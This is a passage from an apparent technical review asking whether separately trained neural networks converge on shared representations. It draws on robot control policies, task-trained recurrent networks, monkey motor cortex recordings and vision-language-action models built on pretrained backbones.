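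The special layer in most of this work is a relative representation. It replaces a state's activation vector $x$ with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of reference states, called anchors:

$$z = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \cos(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_k)\big)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_k$ are the same network's activations for the anchors. Take the two balancing robots, with "forward" and "right" as anchors. A lean halfway between forward and right has the code (0.71, 0.71) in network A and (1, 0) in network B, but the relative code is (0.71, 0.71) in both. Relative codes remove the effect of rotation but not of uneven stretching. A network that encodes forward lean three times as strongly as A would give the relative code (0.95, 0.32) for the same posture.

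Jian and colleagues built their arm policies in two modules. A task module encodes the object and the goal, and a robot module combines this encoding with the joint angles to choose an action. During training, they placed a relative representation with 128 anchors between the modules. To choose the anchors, they ran two ordinary trained policies, pooled the task states these policies visited, clustered the states and took the one nearest each cluster's centre. They then joined task and robot modules that had never trained together, without further training.

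They compared this with the same modules trained without the relative layer, and with ordinary networks cut in half and rejoined. The table gives the results for the three easier combinations of robot and task, as percentages of trials:

| Combination | Outcome | Relative layer | Modules only | Ordinary halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | touched object | 73.0 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 | succeeded | 26.9 | 13.9 | 6.5 |
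| 2 | touched object | 99.9 | 93.5 | 17.9 |
| 2 | succeeded | 24.4 | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| 3 | touched object | 90.8 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 | succeeded | 16.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

The ordinary halves were counted as succeeding in 6.5% and 8.4% of trials without ever touching the object, presumably because the object sometimes started close enough to its goal. Success rates below about 9% are therefore hard to distinguish from never touching the object. By that standard, modules without the relative layer failed in two of the three combinations, and the layer made a real difference in all three. In the five harder combinations, no method did well, and the relative layer gave a higher success rate than the plain modules in only two.

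The touching rates are more puzzling, because the arm still touched the object in 76% to 96% of trials without any alignment. The separately trained modules may already have encoded the object's position in partly similar ways, or the arm may have swept through the part of the table where objects usually lie. Testing with the object in unusual places could distinguish these explanations. The modules also came from different robots or tasks, which is a harder test than changing only the random seed, so failure here doesn't show that modules from two seeds of one policy would fail.

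In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) applied relative representations to policies that take images as input. Their main test was a driving game viewed from above, in which they changed the colour of the grass, the camera zoom, the speed limit or the available actions. They split each policy into an encoder, which processes the image, and a controller, which chooses the action. In ordinary policies, the encoders mapped frames with green grass and frames with red grass to separate regions of activation space. When the policies used relative representations, matching frames had nearly the same representation.

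The method needs anchors that show the same moment in both versions of the game. These were made either by recolouring the pixels or by replaying the same actions in both versions with the same random seed. This handles the closed-loop confound well, since neither policy's driving determines which frames are paired. But the controllers were trained on relative codes from the start, and the layer that computes those codes discards rotation and overall scale by design. The method usefully shows that engineers can make policies compatible, but it is poor evidence that policies become compatible by themselves.

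A later method is more informative about universality because it does not change how policies are trained. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) estimates a transformation between the encoder of one trained policy and the controller of another. The researchers tested it on the driving game and a spacecraft-landing game, combining parts from policies trained with different seeds and on different visual versions. They report that encoders and controllers from standard policies can work together this way. In one comparison, they were unable to train R3L models.

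So ordinary policies can share enough structure for a map fitted after training to connect them, at least in simple games. This evidence is weaker when the map is more flexible, as the stitching experiments with clustered noise showed.

### Thousands of recurrent networks

The largest samples come from recurrent networks trained on short tasks from neuroscience. The experimenter supplies the inputs, and the network's output doesn't change them. This removes the closed-loop confound, but also the feedback from outputs to inputs that makes robot policies different.

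*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, with 30 seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. One task was the three-channel memory task on which Ostrow and colleagues later tested DSA. In another, the network had to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency, and in the third it had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other.

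Researchers compared the networks' geometry with CKA and a related measure, and found that networks clustered by activation function as well as by architecture. To compare mechanisms, they looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same while the input is constant. In the memory task, the eight memory states are stable fixed points, and unstable ones between them route activity from one memory to the next. They nudged each network 100 times from every fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The resulting maps were very similar across architectures.

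The other tasks gave similar results. Networks that produced a sine wave had one fixed point for each requested frequency, and their activity circled that point at roughly that frequency. Networks that added up a signal did so along an approximate line of fixed points, although simple networks used a single direction of activity for this and more elaborate architectures used many.

The result has two limitations. In the memory task, the researchers excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points because their method couldn't compare them. These were fewer than 10% of the networks, but they were the most likely to have a different mechanism. The geometric scores also failed a basic test in the third task, where trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks.

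Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mechanisms. They trained 400 simple recurrent networks on each of three tasks. The networks had 20 to 50 neurons and otherwise identical settings. In one task, a network receives a "ready" pulse, then a "set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must produce its own pulse after another interval of the same length.

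Some networks used one path of activity for both waits. The "ready" pulse started a countdown from the longest interval, and the "set" pulse moved the activity back to an earlier point on the same path. Others used separate paths, and in one example the first wait relied on an oscillation. All of them responded correctly to the intervals used in training. With longer intervals, the countdown ended and triggered a response before the "set" pulse arrived, while the oscillating network kept waiting. A push on a walking robot can similarly reveal differences that normal walking hides.

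Turner and colleagues reduced each of 400 simple networks to a diagram of its states and transitions. Four diagrams covered 93% of the networks, so most networks used one of four solutions. The architecture affected which solutions were common. The most common solution among networks of a more complex type appeared in none of the 400 simple networks.

They also showed that even a very small network can solve a task in several ways. They trained 10,000 networks, each with two neurons and four weights, to move their activity from one point to another in a set time. In some networks the activity came to rest near the target. In others it circled past the target repeatedly, or passed through it once and decayed to zero.

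The two groups may disagree because they chose different tasks. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the earlier tasks required an informative output at every moment, while theirs required one only at the end of a trial. Their own results offer some support, since their networks differed only in degree on a task the earlier study had also used, adding up one of two signals. The memory task that Qian and Pehlevan analysed also fits the conjecture, because it fixed the output at a single moment and allowed very different mechanisms.

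If the conjecture is right, a policy that imitates a demonstrated movement at every time step should have a more predictable mechanism than one rewarded only for the final position of a block. Walking falls in between, because the robot must send useful commands all the time but the reward rarely specifies which ones. Nobody has tested this on robot policies. Task breadth could also matter. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found better agreement between seeds in networks that learned several tasks, though these were not control policies.

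### Monkeys making the same movement

Animals, which have real bodies subject to real physics, have also been compared. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, recorded neurons in the motor cortex of three monkeys as they moved a handle from a central point to one of eight targets. For each session, they reduced the activity to the ten directions in which it varied most. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of signals correlate as strongly as possible.

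After this alignment, the correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from the same monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity could predict another monkey's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on that other monkey's own activity. Four mice that reached for a joystick and pulled it showed the same pattern, but their correlations were lower and their movements varied more.

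Shared behaviour may account for the result. Both monkeys moved their hands smoothly along the same eight paths, so any activity that follows the hand will align, much as any two rhythms align in walking robots. Canonical correlation makes alignment easier to find because it is unaffected by invertible linear transformations of the activity. The ten directions compared also covered only about 60% of the variation in activity.

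Safaie and colleagues addressed this objection in several ways. Aligning randomly chosen stretches of behaviour gave much lower correlations. The agreement remained when monkeys reached for targets in random places and the researchers matched as many as 29 kinds of movement. It was also present while the monkeys waited to move, before the arm could send back signals about its motion. This last result is the most convincing of the three, but the monkeys were preparing for the same eight targets, and that shared structure could still produce some agreement.

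Safaie and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to make the same reaches, with ten seeds for each condition. An extra penalty pushed some networks towards dynamics unlike those of networks trained without it. These networks still reached correctly, so networks can produce the same behaviour with different dynamics. The researchers take this as support for their view that evolution and shared brain development keep animals' dynamics alike.

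The simulation can also support a less biological explanation. The networks became less alike as the penalty grew, so the ordinary networks were the most alike, even though they shared no genome. A shared task and training method may be enough to make dynamics similar unless something makes them differ. In another of the study's controls, different monkeys doing the same task had more similar dynamics than one monkey doing two related tasks, which fits this explanation.

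For robots, this is modest evidence that separately trained controllers with similar bodies and very similar movements will have similar dynamics up to a linear map. It is not evidence about individual neurons or features. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 126 comparisons between sessions come from only three pairs of monkeys.

### How much the evidence can support

The evidence on geometry in control policies comes from four runs of a simulated arm, two pendulum networks shown in a figure, twenty generated pole balancers and some stitched game players. The arm's four runs lined up only after a transformation, which is enough to reject the idea that matching neurons are the norm. The evidence also gives some reason to expect that small policies with the same design, body and task agree in geometry up to something close to a rotation. It isn't enough to estimate how often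 they agree, or how much of that agreement training produced.

None of these studies matched interpretable features across seeds. Chang and colleagues paired neurons but didn't examine what the neurons responded to. For walking policies, a researcher could train ten seeds, record their activations on the same pooled states, and fit two sparse autoencoders to each policy. The overlap between one policy's two autoencoders would show how much the method itself varies. If the overlap between policies were nearly as high, the features would probably be shared. This would take little compute because the policies are small. Comparing all 45 pairs would need only 20 autoencoders, each far smaller than those used for language models.

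The existing evidence is most useful for comparing mechanisms, even though it comes from networks that don't control a body. Experiments on thousands of recurrent networks show that networks trained on the same task may all learn the same mechanism or learn different ones, and that tests within the training range may not reveal which. Someone who explains how one walking policy keeps its balance should therefore check policies trained from at least a few other seeds, under pushes as well as in steady walking, before treating the explanation as general.

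## Do larger models and broader tasks make control policies converge?

Most of the networks compared so far were small, and each had learned one narrow task. The platonic representation hypothesis is about capable models with broad training, so its proponents could fairly object that pole-balancing networks are a poor test of it. Whether the objection holds depends on why size and breadth should matter.

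### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, because each task rules some out. They credit the idea to Cao and Yamins, whose contravariance principle (2024) states that harder goals have fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about matching neurons develops the same idea. Huh and colleagues regard next-word prediction as many tasks in one, so they count language models as broadly trained from the start.

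Another proposed cause of convergence is network size. If one representation is the best possible for a training objective, two large networks can both come close to it, while two small ones may be unable to express it and learn different approximations. This argument assumes a single best representation, which robot tasks often lack. In the two-motor problem, every pair of forces that adds up to 1 earns the full reward. A larger network can match that sum more precisely, but nothing makes two large networks produce the same pair.

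A larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which could work against convergence. Huh and colleagues address this with their remaining cause, a preference for simplicity. Engineers often penalise large weights, and training seems to favour simple fits even without a penalty. If this preference grows stronger with size, large networks should converge on the same simple solution.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks resembled each other more than those that did badly. But the models also differed in architecture, training objective and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task breadth. It also didn't include any control policies.

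### How much do extra tasks rule out?

Suppose each task admits one candidate representation in ten. If three tasks make independent demands, the share that satisfies all of them is

$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

If the three tasks have the same requirements, any representation adequate for one is adequate for all, and the share stays at one in ten. Most sets of tasks are somewhere in between. If 80% of the representations that pass the first task also pass the second, and 90% of those pass the third, the share is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.072$, or about one in fourteen.

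Walking at different speeds probably resembles this last case. At any speed, the policy must track the trunk's tilt, the joints and the feet on the ground. A new speed adds a substantial demand mainly where the gait has to change, and sometimes a policy can keep the same gait. For example, Fu and colleagues' single policy for all speeds kept trotting at high speed.

Tasks with varied objects come closer to having independent requirements. A mug has a handle that the gripper may need to find, an egg breaks under too much force, and a drawer moves only along its rails. A representation that tracks where handles point needn't encode fragility. The tasks still overlap because each requires the object's position, and they would overlap more if the robot lifted everything with the same gentle grasp from above.

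However, manipulation tasks are often loose. If each allows half of all representations rather than a tenth, three independent tasks leave one in eight, slightly more than a single strict walking task leaves. Ten leave about one in a thousand. Training on more tasks can therefore compensate for their looseness, but only if the tasks are numerous and independent.

These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A small share doesn't guarantee similarity. A thousandth of a million candidates is still a thousand representations, which may have little in common.

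### Harder tasks and larger networks

The best experimental test of these ideas uses recurrent networks that don't control a body. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 such networks on four tasks: remembering the latest pulse on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights and stopped once the networks reached the same low error.

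They then measured how much the 50 networks varied at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs. For weights, they reordered the neurons of one network to match the other's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference:

$$d(W_1,W_2) = \min_{P}\,\lVert W_1 - P^{\mathsf T}W_2P\rVert_F$$

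where $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain the recurrent weights and $P$ reorders the neurons.

Huang and colleagues varied four things. One was "feature learning", meaning how far training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it began with. The table shows the general direction of each effect:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
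| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| More feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row supports the contravariance principle for dynamics and behaviour. The principle held when the researchers added channels. In the delay task, it also held when they lengthened the delay or required networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. But the weights became less alike as the dynamics converged. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks move the weights further from their random starting values, so the weights of different networks end up further apart. An interpretability researcher could therefore find the same dynamics in two networks and still need to work out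 separately which connections produce them in each.

The weight results warrant some caution because the distance between two networks depends on the overall size of their weights. If training triples every weight in both networks, the distance also triples, even though the pattern of connections in each is unchanged. A sparsity penalty can likewise reduce the distance by shrinking many weights. For networks of different sizes, the researchers divided the distance by the number of weights, which makes wider networks score as more alike even when they are random and unrelated. The results for dynamics don't depend on this measure.

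More feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour more varied. The researchers suspect that these networks overfitted the training task, because their average error on longer trials also rose. Networks with similar dynamics during familiar trials may therefore respond differently to unfamiliar ones. This is another reason to compare robot policies under pushes as well as in steady walking.

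Making networks larger can also make their dynamics either more or less alike, depending on how they are trained. Wider networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, so Huang and colleagues used a special scaling of weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant. With ordinary scaling, the widest networks on the three-channel memory task learned fewer features of their own, and their dynamics became less alike.

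This study gives less support to the platonic hypothesis than the table suggests. The hypothesis is about geometry, and when Huang and colleagues used a method based on canonical correlation to compare geometry, the four factors did not affect it in the same way as they affected dynamics. The tasks also became harder without becoming much broader. Adding a fourth memory channel repeats the job of the first three with different inputs, whereas a robot that learns to open a drawer as well as lift an egg has to learn a different job. Huang and colleagues also leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work, and many robot tasks are of that kind.

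### The preference for simple solutions

If networks converge because they are all biased toward simple solutions, their convergence may reflect how people train them more than it reflects the world. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these two influences by looking for solutions that ordinary training never finds.

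One of their three tasks was the familiar one of adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicates. They trained 40 ordinary networks on it, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 learned the same solution, in which the running total moves along a line of near-resting states, with one line for each cue.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

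$$\mathcal L' = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda S$$

Here $S$ measures how well linear regression predicts the ordinary network's activity from the new network's, leaving out the part that directly produces the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose this measure over CKA because a network could keep the old solution and still push CKA close to zero by adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

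The penalised networks still solved the task, but with oscillating activity and without storing the total on a line of resting states. Such alternative solutions worked better than the ordinary ones on some difficult tests outside the training conditions. The task therefore allowed several mechanisms, but standard training repeatedly produced the same one. That supports the claim that networks tend towards simple solutions. It also shows that agreement among 40 networks doesn't establish that the task requires their solution, or that it is the best one.

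The preference doesn't always produce agreement. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained to switch between rhythms, a task closer to changing gait. Networks with the same task and training objective developed several different internal structures, although the relative independence of the neurons behind the slow theta rhythm was largely the same across runs. Nobody knows which of these two cases a typical walking policy resembles.

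### One policy for a thousand bodies

Researchers can also broaden robot learning by training on more kinds of bodies. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 four-legged robots and 332 six-legged ones. The robots differed in size, limb proportions, number of knees and range of joint movement. The researchers trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning. They then trained one policy to imitate all the experts, giving it a description of every joint so that it could control bodies with different numbers of motors.

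The researchers set aside a fifth of the robots for testing and varied how many of the rest they used to train the policy. Within one type of body, going from 5% of the training robots to all of them could double the reward on unfamiliar robots. The gains levelled off at about 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids, which are less stable. When they kept only 5% of the bodies and added more data from each, performance soon stopped improving. The full policy also controlled two real robots that weren't in its training set, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree H1.

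So a policy can learn something about walking that carries over to new bodies, but its internal organisation still followed the type of body. The researchers used t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two, to plot the activations from which the policy decodes its motor commands. Humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots formed separate clusters, which divided further by number of knees. Any structure the policy shares between humanoids and six-legged robots was hard to see in the plot.

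The task may require this, because the policy has to send different commands to different bodies and so needs information about each body. The representation could also encode balance the same way for all bodies, in a few directions that the plot doesn't show. The plot also comes from only one trained policy, and the study doesn't compare the representations of two policies trained on the same thousand robots.

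### Human hands and robot grippers

One striking claim of convergence in robotics comes from work on a large vision-language-action model. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied when such a model can learn from videos of people. Volunteers did household tasks while wearing a head camera and, in some recordings, wrist cameras. Software tracked their hands and converted the movements into the same kind of action data that the robot produces. The researchers then treated people as one more type of robot and added no training term to make human and robot representations match.

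They fine-tuned π0.5, the larger of the two vision-language-action models in Cowling's tests, on equal parts of human data and data from the most similar robot task. In each test, only the human data covered the new element:

| Test | New element | Score with robot data only | Score with human data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
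| Clearing a table | new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Without the human videos, the robot could pick up eggs and place them in the cartons, but it did not sort them by colour. The human data for all four tests totalled only 14 hours.

To find out what made this possible, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment from six starting points. The first was a pretrained vision-language model with no robot training. The next four had learned from 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task on the target types of robot, and the last added data from many other robots. Human videos gave no benefit at 0% or 25%, and on the dresser task they may have done harm at the lower levels. The gains were clear at 75% and above, and largest when pretraining included other robots. The amount of data presumably rose with its diversity, so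 the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

Kareer and colleagues also plotted the backbone's final layer with t-SNE. Human and robot data occupied separate regions when the model had no robot pretraining. The regions overlapped more with more diverse pretraining, and they conclude that the model forms representations that don't depend on the body.

This is alignment within one model, while the platonic hypothesis is about alignment between models. A small example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose two models each place three activities along a line, and each gives a human and a robot doing the same activity exactly the same position:

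| | Grasping | Lifting | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Human and robot data overlap perfectly in both models, but lifting is closest to grasping in the first and to pouring in the second, so the models have different geometries. Conversely, two models could organise all their inputs identically while both place human hands and robot grippers far apart.

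It isn't clear that the platonic hypothesis predicts overlap between the representations of a hand and a gripper, because the two are different and an accurate model of reality would include the difference. Merging the representations is useful for choosing actions, since the same movement often works for both.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, provide evidence that the training objective affects this merging. They trained a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as actions, on a fixed set of robot data and between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human recordings. They measured the separation between human and robot features as

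$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{human}} - \mu_{\text{robot}}\rVert}{\sigma}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average feature vector and $\sigma$ is the spread within the two groups. As the human data increased, $R$ fell in the vision-language-action model but showed no consistent fall in the world-action model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that has to predict video must keep track of what the hands look like, while a model that only outputs actions can ignore it. The measure is cruder than it sounds, since $R$ is zero whenever the two averages coincide, even if the model places human grasping next to robot releasing.

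More human data helped both models predict robot actions. As the share of human data used rose from 1% to 100%, the error in the wrist's predicted path on real-robot data fell by 20.2% for the vision-language-action model and 18.8% for the world-action model. Predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip positions did not improve consistently. After further training on a simulated robot, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the first model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the second. With 240 trials each, that is 13 and 14 extra successes, which could be chance if the trials are independent. Broad experience therefore seems to carry over between bodies more for coarse movement than for fine contact, where bodies differ most.

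Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of the backbone. The vision-language-action model gained about as much from human data with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in its backbone as with 4 billion. The world-action model gained less with a 5-billion-parameter backbone than with a 14-billion-parameter one, but those backbones came from different releases and may differ in more than size. Neither comparison measured whether separately trained models became more alike.

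### Parameters, data and variety

Walking policies are tiny by comparison. One with 48 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons, and 12 outputs has about 190,000 parameters, roughly 21,000 times fewer than a backbone of 4 billion. Their training data is less scarce than one might expect:

| Network | Parameters | Training data | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy for one simulated robot | about 190,000 in the example | about 2 billion time steps | one body, one skill |
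| Vision-language-action model in *EgoStudy* | over 4 billion | about 2,200 hours of human and robot recordings, plus the backbone's pretraining | many scenes, objects and tasks |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | over 15 trillion tokens | text on most subjects |

The figure of 2 billion steps is an average from the study with a thousand bodies, where the experts used over 2 trillion steps in total. At 20 frames a second, the recordings in *EgoStudy* contain about 160 million frames. A single walking expert used more than ten times as many steps as *EgoStudy* has frames, but nearly all of those steps came from one robot walking or falling over.

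This weakens part of Huh and colleagues' explanation for the lack of convergence in robotics, which is that slow, expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of training data. For walking, simulators have largely removed the limit on quantity, but the data still lacks the variety that the argument from many tasks depends on. Huh and colleagues also noted that robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world comparable to those for images and text. Policies for different robots often don't receive the same kinds of input.

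### Do small policies count against the hypothesis?

Huh and colleagues list as a limitation that their argument "only holds for intelligences that are optimized to perform well on many tasks". They note that a lane-following car might do its job well using shortcuts or representations "detached from reality". The same might be true of a policy that has learned only to walk forward.

Such policies also fall short because they are small and many sense only their own joints and the tilt of the trunk. Huh and colleagues suggest that two representations can align only as far as their inputs share information. A walking policy without a camera cannot represent the colour of a mug, so it can agree only weakly with a vision model, however well it walks.

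The hypothesis therefore doesn't apply to small, narrow policies, and internal differences between two of them aren't evidence against it. Similarities are hardly evidence for it either, because an easy task and a shared preference for simple solutions can explain them.

If defenders of the hypothesis can dismiss every pair of differing policies as too narrow, no result from robotics could count against it. The headline version of the hypothesis includes no minimum number of tasks or parameters, and nobody has proposed one for robots. A fair test would fix the conditions in advance. Researchers could train policies of several sizes on 1, 10 and 100 manipulation tasks, with several seeds each and no shared pretrained backbone, then compare them on the same recorded observations, with untrained networks as a control. If the hypothesis is right, similarity should rise with both the number of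 tasks and the size of the network. Flat similarity, even among large policies trained on 100 different tasks, would count against the hypothesis. The six levels of pretraining in Kareer and colleagues' experiment come close to this design, but all six started from the same backbone.

If the hypothesis doesn't cover today's walking policies, researchers can't cite it as a reason to expect a feature found in one policy to appear in another.

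## Do vision-language-action models inherit universality from their backbones?

Most large robot policies start as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that can answer questions about images. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) may inherit features for mugs, handles and the word "left" from the VLM. If VLMs share such features with each other, VLAs could share them too, even where nothing about the robot's body or task would have produced them.

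That would be a useful kind of universality for interpretability researchers, but it would come from web data and might not extend to the computation that determines how the robot moves.

### How engineers build a VLA

The backbone of a VLA has two main parts. A vision encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each into a vector. A language model processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction. Both parts learn from large collections of images and text before robot training begins.

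VLA designs differ most in the part that turns the backbone's activations into motor commands. OpenVLA-OFT has a small output head that takes the language model's activations and predicts the next eight actions. π0.5 has a separate action expert that takes the backbone's activations at every layer. The expert uses flow matching to refine random numbers into the next 50 actions in ten steps.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLAs with different backbones:

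| VLA | Pretrained backbone | Part that generates actions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | separate 18-layer expert |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2 with two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP | small output head |
| X-VLA | Florence-Large | separate 24-layer transformer |
| SmolVLA | SmolVLM2 | separate expert, half as wide as the backbone |
| GR00T N1.5 | Eagle, kept frozen | separate 16-layer transformer |

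Action experts usually learn only from robot data, so their weights don't come from a web-trained model. But the backbone can also contain new computation. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned VLMs into policies by adding one extra input token and a small output head. For a backbone of about 3.8 billion parameters, the head had 6.6 million, or less than 0.2% of the total. Most of the computation that controls the arm must therefore happen in the backbone, using weights that robot training has adjusted. So a feature in a VLA's backbone may be inherited from the VLM or learned during robot training.

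### Shared ancestry

Suppose two VLAs built on PaliGemma represent a kitchen scene in nearly the same way. Their backbones started with identical weights, so their representations would be similar even if robot training had changed nothing. The similarity is therefore not independent evidence that networks converge.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let a feature's activation in each VLA be the sum of an inherited part $b$, which is the same in both, and a part learned from robot data, $u_1$ or $u_2$. If the learned parts are unrelated to each other and to $b$, the correlation between the two VLAs is

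$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the inherited part and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of each learned part. With variances of 9 and 1, the correlation is 0.9, although the VLAs have learned nothing in common from their robots.

Grant and colleagues gave the same images to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which have the same backbone but learned to output actions in different forms. The cosine similarity between the two models' average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, then fell gradually to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on different sets of tasks also had similarities of 0.998 to 0.999 in layer 16 and at least 0.973 in the last layer. Their common ancestor can explain this agreement, but a common task can't, since each version trained on different tasks.

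Cosine similarity between averages can be high even when the models differ, because a large component that never changes can dominate it. If one model's activation is (10, 1) and the other's is (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, although the second numbers have opposite signs. So these scores probably overstate how alike the models are.

Backbones with different names can also share pretrained parts. PaliGemma and OpenVLA's backbone contain different language models, but both use a SigLIP vision encoder. To get independent evidence, researchers have to check the history of each part separately.

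Starting from the same pretrained weights does not guarantee similar behaviour, either. All of Cowling's SmolVLA policies did so, yet the policies from some seeds often failed to start moving.

### Testing inherited knowledge with emojis

Robot training can make a VLA worse at using the knowledge in its backbone. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called GrinningFace, in which a simulated arm must place a cube on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. Emojis are common on the web but almost absent from robot recordings. Fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appeared in the task descriptions of the robot dataset used in the study. The backbone, PaliGemma, could describe 89% of the test emojis well enough to tell each one apart from two others.

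A policy can fail by dropping the cube or by choosing the wrong card. The researchers separated the two:

$$\text{overall success} = \text{execution success} \times \text{recognition success}$$

Execution succeeds if the cube ends up on any card. Recognition success is the share of those attempts that end on the right card. Suppose a policy gets the cube onto a card in 90% of attempts but picks one of the three cards at random. Its overall success is $0.9 \times 0.33 \approx 0.30$. A policy that always chose the right card but got the cube onto it only 30% of the time would have the same score. The first policy has good motor skill but shows no sign of its backbone's knowledge, while the second shows that knowledge but has poor motor skill.

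The standard policy was of the first kind. It was trained on 913,000 robot recordings and then on 500 demonstrations of the emoji task, with 100 other emojis reserved for testing. It handled the cube well but recognised few of the reserved emojis.

The researchers then tried several ways to protect the backbone's knowledge. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small addition:

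$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 4.2 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, LoRA adjusts about 66,000.

Using LoRA for the final training on the emoji task improved recognition slightly. Training only the action expert at that stage also helped slightly, but the policy then performed poorly even on emojis it had been trained on. The earlier training on robot recordings had already caused most of the loss in recognition.

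It worked much better to protect the backbone from the earlier stage, either by skipping the large robot dataset or by using it to train only LoRA additions and the action expert. When the final stage also used LoRA, recognition rose above 90% in both cases. However, these policies needed about 20,000 training steps to learn the simple pick-and-place movement, while the standard policy needed 2,000 to 5,000.

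Co-training continues to train the network on image-and-language tasks alongside robot data. Training it to name emojis helped when they were printed and shown on the kind of tabletop used in the test, but not when they were shown on their own. This makes co-training a less clean test of inheritance, since the network practised recognising emojis in the test setting.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a real arm, which only had to touch the right card:

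| Training method | Touched any card | Chose the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Backbone frozen | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Co-training | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Actions as discrete categories | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Additional latent-action targets | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Random choice among three cards would be right about 10 times in 30, so the standard policy did no better than guessing. Frozen backbones, co-training and latent actions were all clearly better than chance, but the samples are too small to rank them. (Latent actions are compressed codes for what changes between video frames, and predicting them gives the backbone a less detailed target than motor commands.)

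Two VLAs with the same backbone can therefore differ in how much inherited knowledge affects their behaviour. The test doesn't show whether robot training erased the feature for a grinning face or whether the feature is still there but no longer influences the arm.

### Comparing different backbones

If web training gives VLMs the features that robots need, a VLA should do much better with a pretrained backbone than without one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested nine publicly available VLMs and versions of them with extra training, 24 in all. They gave every backbone the same kind of output head, the same robot data and similar training settings. The policies received a single camera image but not the arm's joint angles.

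The tests used three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the robot tries to complete five tasks in a row in a scene with unfamiliar colours. SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation after they have trained on real recordings, and Libero-10 consists of ten long tasks. For three backbones, the researchers also trained the same architecture from random weights:

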